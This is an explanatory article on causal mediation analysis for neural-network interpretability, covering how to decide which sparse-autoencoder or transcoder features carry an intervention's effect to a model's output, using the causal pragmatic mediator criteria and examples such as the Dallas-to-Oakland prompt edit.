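# How to identify the learned features that mediate an intervention's effect on a model's output

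## Interventions, learned features and what a mediator is

A mediator is a variable through which a cause produces some or all of its effect. *Clarifying causal mediation analysis for the applied researcher* (Nguyen, Schmid and Stuart, 2019) traces the idea back at least to 1934, and social scientists have long used it to study why a treatment or a training programme works. Researchers who study the internals of neural networks ask a similar question about a change to a network or its input. Such a change alters many internal quantities, but only some of them carry its effect to the output.

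*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight language model that Anthropic released in October 2024, completes the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". The model answers Austin. If "Dallas" is replaced with "Oakland", it answers Sacramento. To produce an answer, the network computes long lists of numbers called activations, which the researchers described using 30 million learned features. Each feature is a number that stays at zero on most text and rises where some pattern occurs, often one that a person can recognise, such as a mention of Texas.

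Few of the 30 million features are active at once. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), the companion paper on method, reports around a hundred for each token (a word or a piece of one). The Dallas prompt has about ten tokens, so about a thousand features are active. A model of this type reads from left to right, so the edit can change only the features at the edited word and after it. That is perhaps a few hundred features here, and it would be thousands if the edit came early in a longer prompt.

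### Features that move, features that matter

Some of the features that the edit changes mediate its effect on the answer. Lindsey and colleagues left the Dallas prompt as it was, suppressed the Texas features and switched on the California features they had found with the Oakland prompt. The model answered Sacramento. The edit therefore changes the state features, and changing them directly is enough to change the answer.

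Other features affect the answer even though the edit hardly changes them. One group, which the researchers labelled "say a capital", promotes the names of capital cities. When they suppressed it, the model completed the sentence with something other than a capital. But both prompts ask for a capital, and suppressing the Dallas features left this group largely unaffected.

Some features change under an intervention without affecting the output. For example, a feature for seaports, if the model has one, would respond to the edit because Oakland is a seaport and Dallas is not, but it would have no bearing on state capitals. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) shows a real feature of a similar kind in Gemma 2, a family of Google models. The feature responds strongly to the word "primary", yet low and medium amplification had no visible effect on the topic of the generated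 text, and high amplification only produced the word "school" repeatedly. Features with little influence seem to be common. Ameisen and colleagues draw diagrams of the active features and the links between them, and they can typically remove nine tenths of the nodes while losing only a fifth of the behaviour that the diagram explains.

Only the state features mediate the edit's effect, because only they both change under the edit and affect the output. In *Operationalizing Complex Causes*, Gultchin, Watson and colleagues (2021) turned these two conditions into statistical criteria and called the features that meet them causal pragmatic mediators. Few cases are as clear as the Dallas example. Lindsey and colleagues report that their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

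Gultchin and colleagues' notation applies to images as well as text. The second example in the table below comes from *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (2026), which describes an edit that turned a green traffic light red in a camera image. The edit strongly shifted a small set of features and changed the driving model's plan from going forward to stopping.

| Symbol | Meaning | Dallas prompt | Driving model |
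|---|---|---|---|
| $W$ | Intervention: the action under study | Replacing "Dallas" with "Oakland" | Turning the light red |
| $Z$ | Covariates: what is already settled beforehand | The original prompt | The original image, the car's past motion, its intended route |
| $X$ | Complex object that the intervention changes | The activations on the edited prompt | The edited image |
| $\phi_i(X,Z)$ | Candidate feature: a number computed from $X$ and $Z$ | "Texas", "say a capital" and the rest | Features of the model's activations |
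| $Y$ | Outcome | $\log P(\text{Sacramento}) - \log P(\text{Austin})$ | The planned trajectory |

A statistical analysis needs many cases, so in practice $W$ ranges over many edits (including no edit at all) and $Z$ over many prompts.

### Observing, intervening and the basic causal terms

Suppose an analyst records a network's activations and outputs over thousands of prompts. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) works through this case using refusals. If the activations $h$ at some layer help predict whether the model refuses a request ($Y$), then $P(Y \mid h) \neq P(Y)$, and the analyst can say that refusal is readable from that layer. This does not show that the layer helps produce the refusal. To test that, the analyst must overwrite the activations with chosen values $\tilde h$, run the rest of the computation, and measure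 $P(Y \mid do(h = \tilde h))$. Judea Pearl's $do$ notation marks a value that someone set rather than one that occurred on its own.

The two probabilities can differ because of a confounder, a common cause of two variables. For example, an earlier layer might represent that a request mentions a weapon, and that representation might both shift the later activations and trigger the refusal by another route. The later activations would then predict refusal, but overwriting them would not affect whether the model refuses.

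Two variables are conditionally independent given a third if, once the third is known, learning one gives no further information about the other. Knowing that a city is Dallas or Houston is enough to identify the state capital as Austin, but someone who already knows that the state is Texas learns nothing more about the capital from the city's name. In symbols, city $\perp$ capital $\mid$ state. Here the state lies between the city and the capital, as a mediator does. A confounder can produce the same pattern, because an association between two effects of a common cause also disappears once the analyst takes that cause into account. Distinguishing a mediator from a confounder requires an intervention or some knowledge of the order in which the variables occur. In a network, the order of the layers provides part of that knowledge.

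Nguyen and colleagues illustrate total, direct and indirect effects with an invented student called Bo. Bo would score 4 on college readiness without a college preparation programme and 9 with it, so the programme's total effect on Bo is 5 points. The programme also raises Bo's self-awareness from low to high. If Bo had attended but self-awareness had stayed low, the score would have been 7. The direct effect, which does not run through self-awareness, is therefore 3 points, and the indirect effect through self-awareness is the remaining 2. The two effects can have opposite signs. For Ben, another invented student, the direct effect is −2 and the indirect effect is +1, so the programme does harm overall even though its effect through self-awareness is positive.

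Nobody can observe what would happen if Bo attended but self-awareness didn't change. With a network, an experimenter can come much closer by running the Oakland prompt while holding the state features at the values they had for Dallas. Any remaining change in the answer is the edit's direct effect with respect to those features. There may well be a direct effect, because Lindsey and colleagues found a shortcut from Dallas to Austin alongside the route through Texas. An effect is always direct only relative to a chosen set of features. The shortcut presumably runs through other features, which a longer list of candidates might include.

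### Crude and exact interventions

Definitions that use $do$ assume that someone could set the variable, but for many variables it is unclear what that would involve. For example, total cholesterol is made up of several kinds, which affect the heart differently. Different mixes of these kinds can give the same total, so setting the total to a given level has no single effect on the heart.

This problem is much worse for texts and images. Swapping one whole text for another changes everything about it at once, so the swap does not isolate a cause. And "make this prompt more polite" describes hundreds of different rewrites, each of which also alters length, vocabulary or tone. *How to Make Causal Inferences Using Texts* (2018) points out that analysts can usually randomise which text a reader sees, but they cannot directly manipulate the latent features inside the text whose effects they want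 to measure. Gultchin and colleagues conclude that $do(x)$ has no clear meaning for such objects, and they work with "crude interventions" instead. These are actions, such as prescribing a drug or editing a headline, that someone can carry out precisely but that change many parts of $X$ together. Swapping Dallas for Oakland is crude in this sense because it changes the city's size, coastline and spelling as well as its state.

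An experimenter can set a network's activations directly, because a network is a program that can be paused, changed at any position and resumed. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) gives the example of a small network that takes two inputs and answers true if its output is above zero. On the input (0, 1), its two hidden units take the values −0.34 and 0.94, and the output is −1.2, so the answer is false. If the experimenter sets the first hidden unit to 1.34 and leaves the input alone, the output becomes 0.48 and the answer becomes true, so the experimenter knows exactly which intervention changed the answer.

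Although an experimenter can set a unit to an exact value, such as 1.34, this may not change just one concept, because a single unit usually represents a mix of concepts.

### How a sparse autoencoder produces features

*The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) surveys the internal units that researchers have tried as mediators. Whole layers hold too much information to explain anything specific. Individual neurons are easy to search one by one, but many respond to several unrelated things, such as capitalised words, animal names and one-digit numbers in the survey's hypothetical example. A common explanation is that networks represent more concepts than they have neurons by giving each concept a direction in activation space, which is a weighted mixture of neurons. There are infinitely many possible directions, so researchers cannot try them all and must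 train a second model to propose some.

The sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a popular model for this job. It takes an activation vector $h$ from one place in the network and passes it through an encoder and a decoder:

$$f = \sigma(E h + b_E), \qquad \hat h = D f + b_D = b_D + \sum_i f_i d_i .$$

The SAE learns the matrices $E$ and $D$ and the offsets $b_E$ and $b_D$. The function $\sigma$ sets negative entries (and, in some versions, small positive ones) to zero. Each entry $f_i$ is the activation of one latent, and the matching column $d_i$ of $D$ is that latent's direction. If a Texas latent has activation 4, the decoder adds four times the Texas direction to its reconstruction $\hat h$. Training pushes $\hat h$ towards $h$ and penalises large or numerous activations, so the SAE learns to rebuild each vector from a few latents out of a large dictionary. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks,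 Rager and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs with 64 latents per dimension of $h$ on a very small language model. The reconstructions left out between 1 and 15% of the variance in $h$, and this remainder, $\varepsilon = h - \hat h$, can also affect the output.

The features in the Dallas example come from a cross-layer transcoder, which is closely related to the SAE. Both have an encoder, a decoder and a penalty on feature activity, but the transcoder reads the activations at one layer and predicts what the network's blocks of neurons will output at that layer and the later ones, rather than reconstructing its input.

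With an SAE in hand, an exact intervention on activations becomes an intervention on latents. *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026), which deals with models that act on what they see and on verbal instructions, gives the usual recipe. To move a chosen set $S$ of latents from $f_i$ to new values $f_i'$, add only the difference to the original vector:

$$h' = h + \sum_{i \in S} (f_i' - f_i)\, d_i .$$

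The remainder $\varepsilon$ and the contributions of all other latents do not change. Setting $f_i'$ to zero removes a latent's contribution, and doubling $f_i$ amplifies it. Steering and patching, two standard ways to test a feature's effect, are variants of this edit.

An SAE learns directions that help reconstruct activations, and its training does not use $Y$. A direction can therefore be very useful for reconstruction but have no influence on the answer. The latents are candidate mediators, and training does not identify which of them mediate a given effect.

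### Why look for mediators and not just predictors

Finding latents that predict an output is comparatively easy, and a good predictor is enough for some purposes, such as raising an alarm when the model is about to refuse. But how well a latent predicts the output is a poor guide to what intervening on it will do. In an example from *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026), switching off the latent ranked first by statistical association barely changed the answer, while switching off the latent ranked 23rd changed it.

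One reason to identify mediators is to explain an effect that has already occurred. Mueller and colleagues ask whether a model refused a request because it represented the request as toxic or because the request mentioned a particular demographic group. Both features might predict refusal equally well on the available prompts. But a model that relies on the mention of a group will also refuse harmless questions about that group, and it may comply with toxic requests that don't mention one.

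Mediators also help to predict the effects of interventions that nobody has evaluated yet, which was Gultchin and colleagues' main purpose. Once past interventions have shown how the outcome $Y$ depends on the features $X$, an analyst can measure only how a new intervention changes the features and predict the outcome from that. This helps when the outcome is slow or expensive to measure. It works only if $Y$ depends on the features in the same way across interventions, and if the new intervention affects $Y$ only through $X$. The second condition is easy to meet for an edited prompt, since everything the model does with the prompt after a given layer depends on that layer's activations. It is harder to meet for fine-tuning, which can also alter the later layers. With either kind of intervention, the prediction is unreliable if a feature predicts the outcome only through a confounder, because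 the intervention may change that feature a lot without changing the outcome.

The third use is to replace a crude intervention with a more targeted one. Marks and colleagues started from a classifier meant to recognise people's professions, trained on data in which gender predicted profession perfectly. On balanced data, it got the profession right 61.9% of the time, and its answers matched the person's gender 87.4% of the time. The researchers found the features that had a causal effect on the classifier's output, and a person picked out those unrelated to the task. Switching these features off raised accuracy on profession to 88.5% and lowered the match with gender to 54.0%, close to chance, without any new training data in which gender did not perfectly predict profession.

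## The two criteria for a causal pragmatic mediator

### The diagram and its assumptions

Gultchin and colleagues base their definition on a diagram of how the intervention, the covariates, the complex object and the outcome depend on one another. Its main line is

$$F \longrightarrow W \longrightarrow X \longrightarrow Y ,$$

and the covariates $Z$ have arrows into $W$, $X$ and $Y$. The one new symbol, $F$, is a regime indicator, a label for how $W$ came by its value. In ordinary records $W$ often depends on $Z$. Doctors might give a drug mainly to older patients, for example. In the regime $F = do(w)$, every patient gets $w$ regardless of age.

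$F$ is not a random variable, since nobody assigns probabilities to the regimes. Gultchin and colleagues took this approach from Dawid's *Decision-theoretic foundations for statistical causality* (2020), in which a quantity is independent of the regime if its distribution is the same in all regimes. *Extended Conditional Independence and Applications in Causal Inference* (2015) gives a small example in which every patient takes a placebo in one regime and a drug that does nothing in the other. The outcome has the same distribution in both regimes, with a mean of 1, so it is independent of the regime even though the regime was not chosen at random.

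The diagram rests on weaker assumptions than the causal graphs in Pearl's work. Gultchin and colleagues do not assume that anyone could set $X$, or that $X$ and $Z$ have no hidden common cause. A missing arrow stands only for an independence, and two independences matter most.

One criterion is $Y \perp F \mid \{W, Z\}$, which means that, given the intervention $W$ and the covariates $Z$, the outcome $Y$ does not depend on whether someone imposed the intervention or it came about in the usual way. This rules out an unrecorded common cause of $W$ and $Y$, such as a symptom that a doctor noticed but did not write down. An experimenter who assigns prompt edits at random doesn't need to worry about such a cause.

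The other criterion is $Y \perp \{F, W\} \mid \{X, Z\}$. Given the complex object and the covariates, the intervention gives no further information about the outcome, so $W$ affects $Y$ only through $X$. For example, if readers see just an edited headline, the edit can amuse them only through the text. The assumption would fail if they also saw the name of a famous comedian who made the edit.

With these assumptions, the method of predicting a new intervention $w^*$ from the outcomes of old ones becomes a formula:

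$$\mathbb{E}[Y \mid do(w^*), z] = \int \mathbb{E}[Y \mid x, z]\; p(x \mid w^*, z)\, dx .$$

We can estimate the first factor from old interventions and the second by measuring what $w^*$ does to $X$. The old data must also cover the kinds of $x$ that the new intervention produces. If every past edit swapped one American city for another, we have little basis for predicting what the model does with "Lyon".

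### What makes the mediation pragmatic

Gultchin and colleagues call $X$ a pragmatic mediator because, for a stated collection of interventions, it lets an analyst split the model of how $W$ affects $Y$ into a model of $W$ and $X$ and a model of $X$ and $Y$. The analyst doesn't have to explain what it would mean to set a whole text or image to a value. The claim that $X$ is a mediator covers only the interventions in that collection.

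*Causal and Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Gultchin, 2023) describes parallel work on outcomes that take a long time to appear. This work uses a "surrogate index", which combines a new programme's short-term results with records of older programmes' long-term outcomes. The short-term results play the role of $X$. The two criteria are meant to identify which parts of $X$ carry the effect, which the surrogate index work does not try to do.

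Counterfactual mediation, the kind in the example of Bo and the college preparation programme, starts from a more demanding definition. Wei, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *On Efficient Inference of Causal Effects with Multiple Mediators*, give the standard formula for what statisticians call the natural indirect effect. Here it is with $W = 1$ for the intervention, $W = 0$ for its absence and $M$ for the mediators:

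$$IE = \mathbb{E}\Big[\mathbb{E}\big[Y \mid do(W{=}0,\, M{=}M^{(1)})\big]\Big] - \mathbb{E}\big[Y \mid do(W{=}0)\big].$$

$M^{(1)}$ is the value the mediators would have taken under the intervention. For Bo, the formula combines no programme with the self-awareness Bo would have had after the programme, a state nobody can observe.

Statisticians have a version that needs weaker assumptions. Loh, Moerkerke and colleagues (2020), in *Non-linear Mediation Analysis with High-dimensional Mediators whose Causal Structure is Unknown*, study "interventional" effects, which replace Bo's own hypothetical self-awareness with a random draw from the self-awareness of students who attended. These effects are therefore defined for a population instead of an individual. *Practical challenges in mediation analysis* points out that analysts can estimate them even when the intervention changes a common cause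 of the mediator and the outcome, in which case they can't estimate the natural effects.

Both versions still involve setting the mediator to some value. Gultchin and colleagues drop that step and define a mediator entirely by which recorded variables depend on which. This makes the definition usable for texts and images, but meeting it doesn't guarantee that changing a feature by hand would change the outcome. They put "total effect" and "direct effect" in quotation marks when describing the criteria because the criteria test associations, and whether an association reflects an effect depends on the assumptions.

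### The criteria

The analyst begins with a list of $d$ candidate features, written $\Phi = \{\phi_1, \dots, \phi_d\}$, which can come from experts or from a trained model such as an SAE. Write $\Phi_{\setminus i}$ for every feature on the list except $\phi_i$. Then $\phi_i$ is a causal pragmatic mediator if and only if

$$\text{(i)}\quad \phi_i \not\perp W \mid Z \qquad\text{and}\qquad \text{(ii)}\quad \phi_i \not\perp Y \mid \{\Phi_{\setminus i},\, Z\}.$$

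A feature meets the first criterion if its distribution differs between interventions among cases with the same covariates. It meets the second if it still gives information about the outcome among cases with the same covariates and the same values of all other features.

A feature can meet the first criterion even if the intervention has no average effect on it, because its distribution only has to differ at some value of $Z$. For example, an edit that makes prompts more formal might raise a feature for legal language on business prompts but lower it on prompts about crime, where the edit replaces slang about the courts with neutral words. The two changes could cancel across the data set, but the feature would still depend on the edit for a given prompt.

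### Why the covariates stay fixed in both criteria

Covariates often influence both which intervention takes place and the features. Suppose a research team swaps city names in geography prompts and leaves arithmetic prompts alone. A feature that is active on all geography text will be much more active in the edited prompts than in the unedited ones, even though no edit changed it. Comparing edited and unedited versions of the same prompt removes this false association.

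If the team instead chose at random which prompts to edit, $W$ and $Z$ would be independent. Gultchin and colleagues note that the analyst can then test whether the feature is associated with $W$ without fixing $Z$, provided that the feature depends on $X$ and not just on $Z$.

$Z$ matters in the second criterion because it can affect the outcome by a route outside $X$. For example, age affects the activity of many genes, but it also affects recovery from illness in ways unrelated to those genes. A gene whose activity merely rises with age would therefore predict recovery among patients of different ages, but not among patients of the same age.

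Randomising the intervention does not help here. It breaks the link between $Z$ and $W$, but age still affects both gene activity and recovery.

### Why only the second criterion fixes the other features

Features on the same list are often correlated, which is a good reason to hold the others fixed when testing whether one of them and the outcome are dependent. For example, many Californian cities are ports, so over thousands of city swaps a seaport feature would help predict whether the model answers Sacramento. But among prompts with the same values for the state features, the seaport feature would not improve the prediction, so it would fail the second criterion.

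It is less obvious why the first criterion should leave the other features free. The reason comes from the model that Gultchin and colleagues use for the outcome:

$$Y = \theta_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{d} \theta_i\, \phi_i(X, Z) + \varepsilon .$$

The error $\varepsilon$ is independent of the rest and averages zero. The weight $\theta_i$ is the change in $Y$ when $\phi_i$ rises by one unit and the other features stay fixed, so it is the feature's direct effect on the outcome.

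Now take the average over all the cases with covariates $z$ under intervention $w$. Since $W$ affects $Y$ only through $X$, the weights are the same for every $w$, and the average passes through the sum:

$$\mathbb{E}[Y \mid do(w), z] = \theta_0 + \sum_{i} \theta_i\, \mathbb{E}[\phi_i \mid w, z].$$

To find the effect of choosing $w$ over some alternative $w'$, subtract one such average from the other. The constant $\theta_0$ cancels:

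$$\mathbb{E}[Y \mid do(w), z] - \mathbb{E}[Y \mid do(w'), z] = \sum_{i} \underbrace{\big(\mathbb{E}[\phi_i \mid w, z] - \mathbb{E}[\phi_i \mid w', z]\big)}_{\text{total effect of } W \text{ on } \phi_i} \times \underbrace{\theta_i}_{\substack{\text{direct effect}\\ \text{of } \phi_i \text{ on } Y}} .$$

The difference in brackets is the total effect of $W$ on the feature. It includes changes that reach the feature through other features, because the derivation doesn't hold those fixed while $W$ changes. Each feature therefore contributes this total effect times the feature's direct effect on $Y$. The contribution is zero if either factor is zero, and each criterion corresponds to one of the factors.

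The correspondence is imperfect because an intervention could make a feature more variable without changing its average. The feature would then meet the first criterion but contribute nothing to the average effect.

### The sum in numbers

Suppose an intervention $W$ raises feature 1 by 2. Each unit of feature 1 raises feature 2 by 0.8, and $W$ affects feature 2 only through feature 1. The direct effects on $Y$ are 0.1 for feature 1 and 0.5 for feature 2.

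$W$ affects $Y$ by two routes. One goes through feature 1 alone and contributes $2 \times 0.1 = 0.2$. The other goes through feature 1 and then feature 2 and contributes $2 \times 0.8 \times 0.5 = 0.8$. The true effect of $W$ on $Y$ is therefore 1.0. Calculating a total effect by multiplying the coefficients along each route and adding the products is called the path method. In *Inference for Individual Mediation Effects and Interventional Effects*, Chakrabortty, Nandy and Li (2018) credit this method to Sewall Wright's work of 1921.

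The table compares four ways of assigning the effect to the features. The total effect of $W$ on feature 2 is $2 \times 0.8 = 1.6$. The total effect of feature 1 on $Y$ is $0.1 + 0.8 \times 0.5 = 0.5$. The total and direct effects of feature 2 on $Y$ are both 0.5.

| Effect of $W$ on the feature × effect of the feature on $Y$ | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total × direct | 2 × 0.1 = 0.2 | 1.6 × 0.5 = 0.8 | **1.0** |
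| Total × total | 2 × 0.5 = 1.0 | 1.6 × 0.5 = 0.8 | 1.8 |
| Direct × direct | 2 × 0.1 = 0.2 | 0 × 0.5 = 0 | 0.2 |
| Direct × total | 2 × 0.5 = 1.0 | 0 × 0.5 = 0 | **1.0** |

Multiplying total effects by total effects gives 1.8 because it counts the route through both features twice, once for each feature, while multiplying direct effects by direct effects gives 0.2 because it omits that route. The first criterion would also miss this route if it held the other features fixed. Feature 2 changes only because feature 1 does, so with feature 1 fixed, feature 2 would appear not to respond to $W$. The analyst would then discard feature 2, even though four fifths of the effect passes through it.

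Fixing the other features can also create a dependence where there was none. Suppose $W$ is either 0 or 2 and has no influence on feature A, and feature B equals A plus $W$. Among cases where B is 3, A must be 3 when $W$ is 0 and 1 when $W$ is 2. An analyst who fixed B would conclude that A responds to the intervention.

### What the other products mean

The 1.0 for feature 1 in the second row correctly measures a different quantity, the "individual mediation effect." Chakrabortty and colleagues define this as the part of the total effect that would disappear if someone held the feature constant and let the rest respond. They show that, in linear systems, it equals the intervention's total effect on the feature times the feature's total effect on the outcome. Holding feature 1 constant would also stop the intervention from reaching feature 2, so the whole effect of 1.0 would disappear. Holding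 feature 2 constant would remove 0.8.

Both numbers are right, but they overlap, so they do not add up to the effect of $W$. Chakrabortty and colleagues warn that such a sum can be wrong unless the mediators are independent of one another given the treatment.

Wei and colleagues separate out the overlap by splitting each mediator's total contribution into a direct part and a part that it passes on through later mediators. Feature 1 contributes 0.2 directly and passes on 0.8, while feature 2 contributes 0.8 directly and passes on nothing. The direct parts add up to 1.0. The total contributions add up to 1.8, and the excess is the 0.8 that feature 1 passes on. *A Review of Causal Decision Making* (2025) likewise splits a treatment's indirect effect into one direct contribution for each mediator.

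The last row of the table also gives the correct sum. It assigns each route to the first feature on it, whereas the product of total and direct effects assigns each route to the last. The two methods are equally good as arithmetic, but assigning routes to the last feature is preferable because the analyst can then ignore how the features affect one another.

To find the total effect of feature 1 on $Y$, an analyst must let feature 2 respond to feature 1, but must fix any feature that influences both feature 1 and $Y$. This requires knowing the causal order of the features. Chakrabortty and colleagues had to estimate that order from data, and observational data usually fit several orders equally well. The two criteria don't require the order because the first fixes none of the other features and the second fixes all of them.

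Loh and colleagues defined their indirect effects in a similar way and for a similar reason. Their effect through a mediator combines every route from the treatment to that mediator, followed by the direct step to the outcome, and an analyst can estimate it without knowing the causal order of the mediators. The topics of a text or the regions of an image may have no such order. Gultchin remarks that it is hard to talk about the pixels of an image as causes of each other.

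The simple sum depends on the linear outcome model. Suppose that two features are each on or off and that $Y$ is 1 only when both are on. Without the intervention, exactly one feature is on in every case, and each is on half the time. With the intervention, both are on in half the cases and both are off in the other half. The average of $Y$ rises from 0 to 0.5, but each feature is still on half the time, so neither meets the first criterion. Loh and colleagues call this an effect through the mediators' mutual dependence, which no single mediator can account for.

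Gultchin and colleagues regard the linear form as a mild restriction because the candidates can include more complicated functions of $X$, such as a feature that is active only when both of the others are. But including such a combination alongside its parts causes a problem for the second criterion, because fixing the parts also fixes the combination.

### A chain in which only the last feature qualifies

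Gultchin and colleagues give a short example that shows how narrow their definition is. Suppose that $X$ has three parts, which form a causal chain leading to the outcome:

$$X_1 \longrightarrow X_2 \longrightarrow X_3 \longrightarrow Y .$$

There are no other arrows, and the available interventions can act directly only on $X_1$ and $X_2$. If the list of features describes all three parts well, only features of $X_3$ are causal pragmatic mediators.

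Features of $X_1$ and $X_2$ meet the first criterion because the interventions act on them directly. They fail the second because $X_3$ is also on the list, and once the analyst knows $X_3$, $X_1$ and $X_2$ give no further information about $Y$. Features of $X_3$ meet the second criterion because nothing comes between $X_3$ and $Y$. They also meet the first, even though no intervention acts on $X_3$ directly, because that criterion concerns total effects, which include indirect ones.

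In ordinary usage, all three parts mediate the effect of an intervention that acts directly on $X_1$ alone, because holding any of them constant would block that effect completely. A causal pragmatic mediator, however, is the last listed feature on a route from the intervention to the outcome, so a feature that fails the criteria may still be an essential step on that route.

The result also depends on which features are listed. If the analyst removes every feature of $X_3$ from the list, features of $X_2$ qualify instead, even though the system has not changed.

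This matters a great deal in neural networks, where information passes through many layers. In the Dallas example, the features for Texas and California change with the edit and help determine the answer. Suppose the list also included features from a later layer that promote the words "Austin" and "Sacramento". If the state features influenced the answer only through those word features, they would fail the second criterion. The analyst would correctly learn that the edit changes which word the model is about to produce, but this would explain little about why the answer changes.

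One way to avoid double counting is to take all the candidates from a single layer. A network computes each layer's activations from those of the layer before, so features in the same layer do not cause one another within a single pass. Each feature's total effect on the output is therefore the same as its direct effect relative to the list of candidates. The analyst still has to choose the layer, and different layers will give different mediators.

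Gultchin and colleagues are interested in the last step, $X_3$, because a new intervention might target it directly and "short-circuit" the rest of the mechanism. A drug that acted on $X_3$ would work even in a patient whose $X_1$ or $X_2$ responded poorly to the existing treatment. The earlier steps may be more interesting to someone who wants to understand how the existing treatment works.

### Four classes of feature

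The criteria divide the candidate features into four classes by what each contributes to the average outcome $\mathbb{E}[Y \mid do(w), z]$. The class names come from Gultchin's thesis. The examples use the city swap again, with the log probability of the answer "Sacramento" as the outcome.

| Class | Second criterion | Dependence on $W$ and $Z$ | Contribution to the average outcome | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
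| Zero-shift | Fails | Any | None, because $\theta_i = 0$ | A seaport feature |
| Constant-shift | Meets | Independent of both | The same amount in every case | A feature that reflects random noise in the activations |
| $W$-invariant-shift | Meets | Depends on $Z$, but not on $W$ given $Z$ | Varies with the prompt, not with the edit | "Say a capital" |
| $W$ causal shift | Meets | Depends on $W$ given $Z$ | Varies with the edit | The California features |

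Only features with a $W$ causal shift are causal pragmatic mediators. The contributions of the other three classes are either zero or cancel when we subtract the average outcome under one intervention from the average under another. The $W$-invariant features still matter for predicting the outcome itself rather than the effect of an edit.

A simulation by Gultchin and colleagues includes examples of three of the classes. They started from small images of simple patterns, such as a cross or a diamond, and brightened the pixels around a chosen location. Four features summarised the four quarters of each image, and the outcome was a weighted sum of the features, with weights 0.7, 0, 0 and −0.5. In statistical tests, the first three features varied with the location of the change. The first is therefore a causal pragmatic mediator. The second and third are zero-shift features, because they respond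 to the intervention but have zero weight. The fourth has a large weight but depends on the original pattern and not on the intervention, so it is $W$-invariant.

The features in their study of edited headlines are less artificial. Participants in an earlier experiment replaced a word or name in a news headline to make it funny. The distance in meaning between the new word and the rest of the headline depends on the choice of word, so it can be a mediator if it also affects how funny the result is. The position of the replaced word does not depend on which word replaces it. Position might affect the humour, since a surprise may work better at the end, but it would do so equally for every replacement, so it is $W$-invariant.

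Constant-shift features are harder to find in a neural network. Most networks give the same activations whenever they receive the same input. If $Z$ is the full prompt and $W$ is the exact edit, the two together determine every feature, so a feature independent of both must be a constant. Constant-shift features therefore exist only if the computation is partly random, or if $Z$ and $W$ are rough summaries, such as the topic of the prompt and the type of edit.

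The zero-shift class includes two kinds of feature that an investigator would want to distinguish. A seaport feature is in the class because it has no influence on the answer. $X_1$ and $X_2$ in the chain are also in the class, although they carry the effect to $X_3$. The criteria do not distinguish the two kinds because, in both cases, the feature gives no information about $Y$ once the analyst knows the others.

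A feature can also change class when the analyst changes the outcome or the interventions. The "say a capital" group promotes Austin and Sacramento alike, so if the outcome is the difference between their log probabilities, the group should have little or no weight and would be a zero-shift feature. If the interventions included replacing the word "capital" with "largest city", the group would respond to some of them and could become a mediator.

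## The selection procedure and the experiments that tested it

To apply the two criteria, an analyst must estimate how much each candidate feature contributes to the outcome and test whether the intervention changes that feature. Gultchin and colleagues give an algorithm for each task. The first estimates the weights $\theta_i$ and uses them to predict the outcomes of new interventions. The second takes the features with nonzero weight and keeps those that the intervention changes.

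### Algorithm 1: predict the features, then the outcome

The analyst needs the covariates, features and outcome of each case under past interventions, but only the features under a new intervention $w^*$. For example, a team might have human ratings of a model's answers under twenty types of prompt edit and only the model's activations under a twenty-first.

1. Using the past cases, train a model to predict each feature from the intervention and the covariates, $\hat g_i(w,z) \approx \mathbb{E}[\phi_i \mid w,z]$. Any regression method will do.
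2. Regress the outcome on these predictions with a lasso penalty:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\Big(y_j - \theta_0 - \sum_{i=1}^{d}\theta_i\,\hat g_i(w_j,z_j)\Big)^2 + \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{d}|\theta_i| .$$

3. Train a new model $\hat g^*_i(z)$ on the cases that received $w^*$, for which no outcomes are necessary.
4. Predict the outcome of $w^*$ for a case with covariates $z$ as $\hat\theta_0 + \sum_i \hat\theta_i\, \hat g^*_i(z)$.

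The first term in step 2 measures prediction error. The second is the lasso penalty, which grows with the absolute size of each weight, so a feature that barely improves the prediction gets a weight of exactly zero. A larger $\lambda$ produces more zeros. Analysts usually choose $\lambda$ by cross-validation: they fit the model on part of the data with several values of $\lambda$ and keep the value that gives the best predictions on the rest.

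Step 3 is necessary because Gultchin and colleagues do not assume that one intervention's effect on the features gives any information about another's. Only the weights carry over from the old interventions to the new one.

Gultchin and colleagues regress the outcome on predicted features, even though the records contain the real ones, because someone choosing an intervention for a new case knows $w$ and $z$ but cannot yet observe the features.

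A second advantage comes from the theory of instrumental variables. An instrument is a variable that changes the features and affects the outcome only through them. Schur, Pfister and colleagues (2026), in *Many Experiments, Few Repetitions, Unpaired Data, and Sparse Effects*, point out that when the instrument is a label for the experimental condition, the standard two-stage regression amounts to averaging the features and the outcome within each condition, then regressing the average outcomes on the average features.

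Suppose healthier patients have both a more active gene and a better recovery. Across individual patients, the gene would predict recovery even if it had no effect on it. But random assignment gives every treatment about the same share of healthy patients, so differences between the treatment averages do not reflect health.

This works only with enough cases in each condition. With few cases, some treatments will get more healthy patients by chance, and averaging will not fully remove the false association. Schur and colleagues find a different bias when the features and outcomes come from separate cases, which is unavoidable when measuring a cell's genes destroys the cell. Noise in the average features then shrinks the estimated weights towards zero. If the noise varies as much as the true averages do, the estimate is about half the true weight, and adding more conditions doesn't fix it.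 They correct this by splitting each condition's cases into groups and combining averages only across different groups, so that the errors are independent.

The first stage can be redundant in a neural network. When the full prompt and the exact edit determine every feature, a perfect first-stage model would reproduce the features. Step 2 would then be an ordinary lasso regression of the outcome on the features, without the protection that averaging provides. The first stage averages only if $W$ and $Z$ are rough summaries of the prompt and the edit.

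### Algorithm 2: test whether the intervention changes each feature

The second algorithm starts from the features with nonzero weight, which stand in for those that meet the second criterion. It tests each of them against the first criterion:

1. On a training set, fit one model that predicts the feature from the covariates alone, $g_i^0(z)$, and another that also uses the intervention, $g_i^1(z,w)$.
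2. On separate test cases, calculate the absolute error of each model.
3. Test whether the errors of the second model tend to be smaller.
4. If the p-value is at or below a chosen level $\alpha$, add the feature to the list of mediators.

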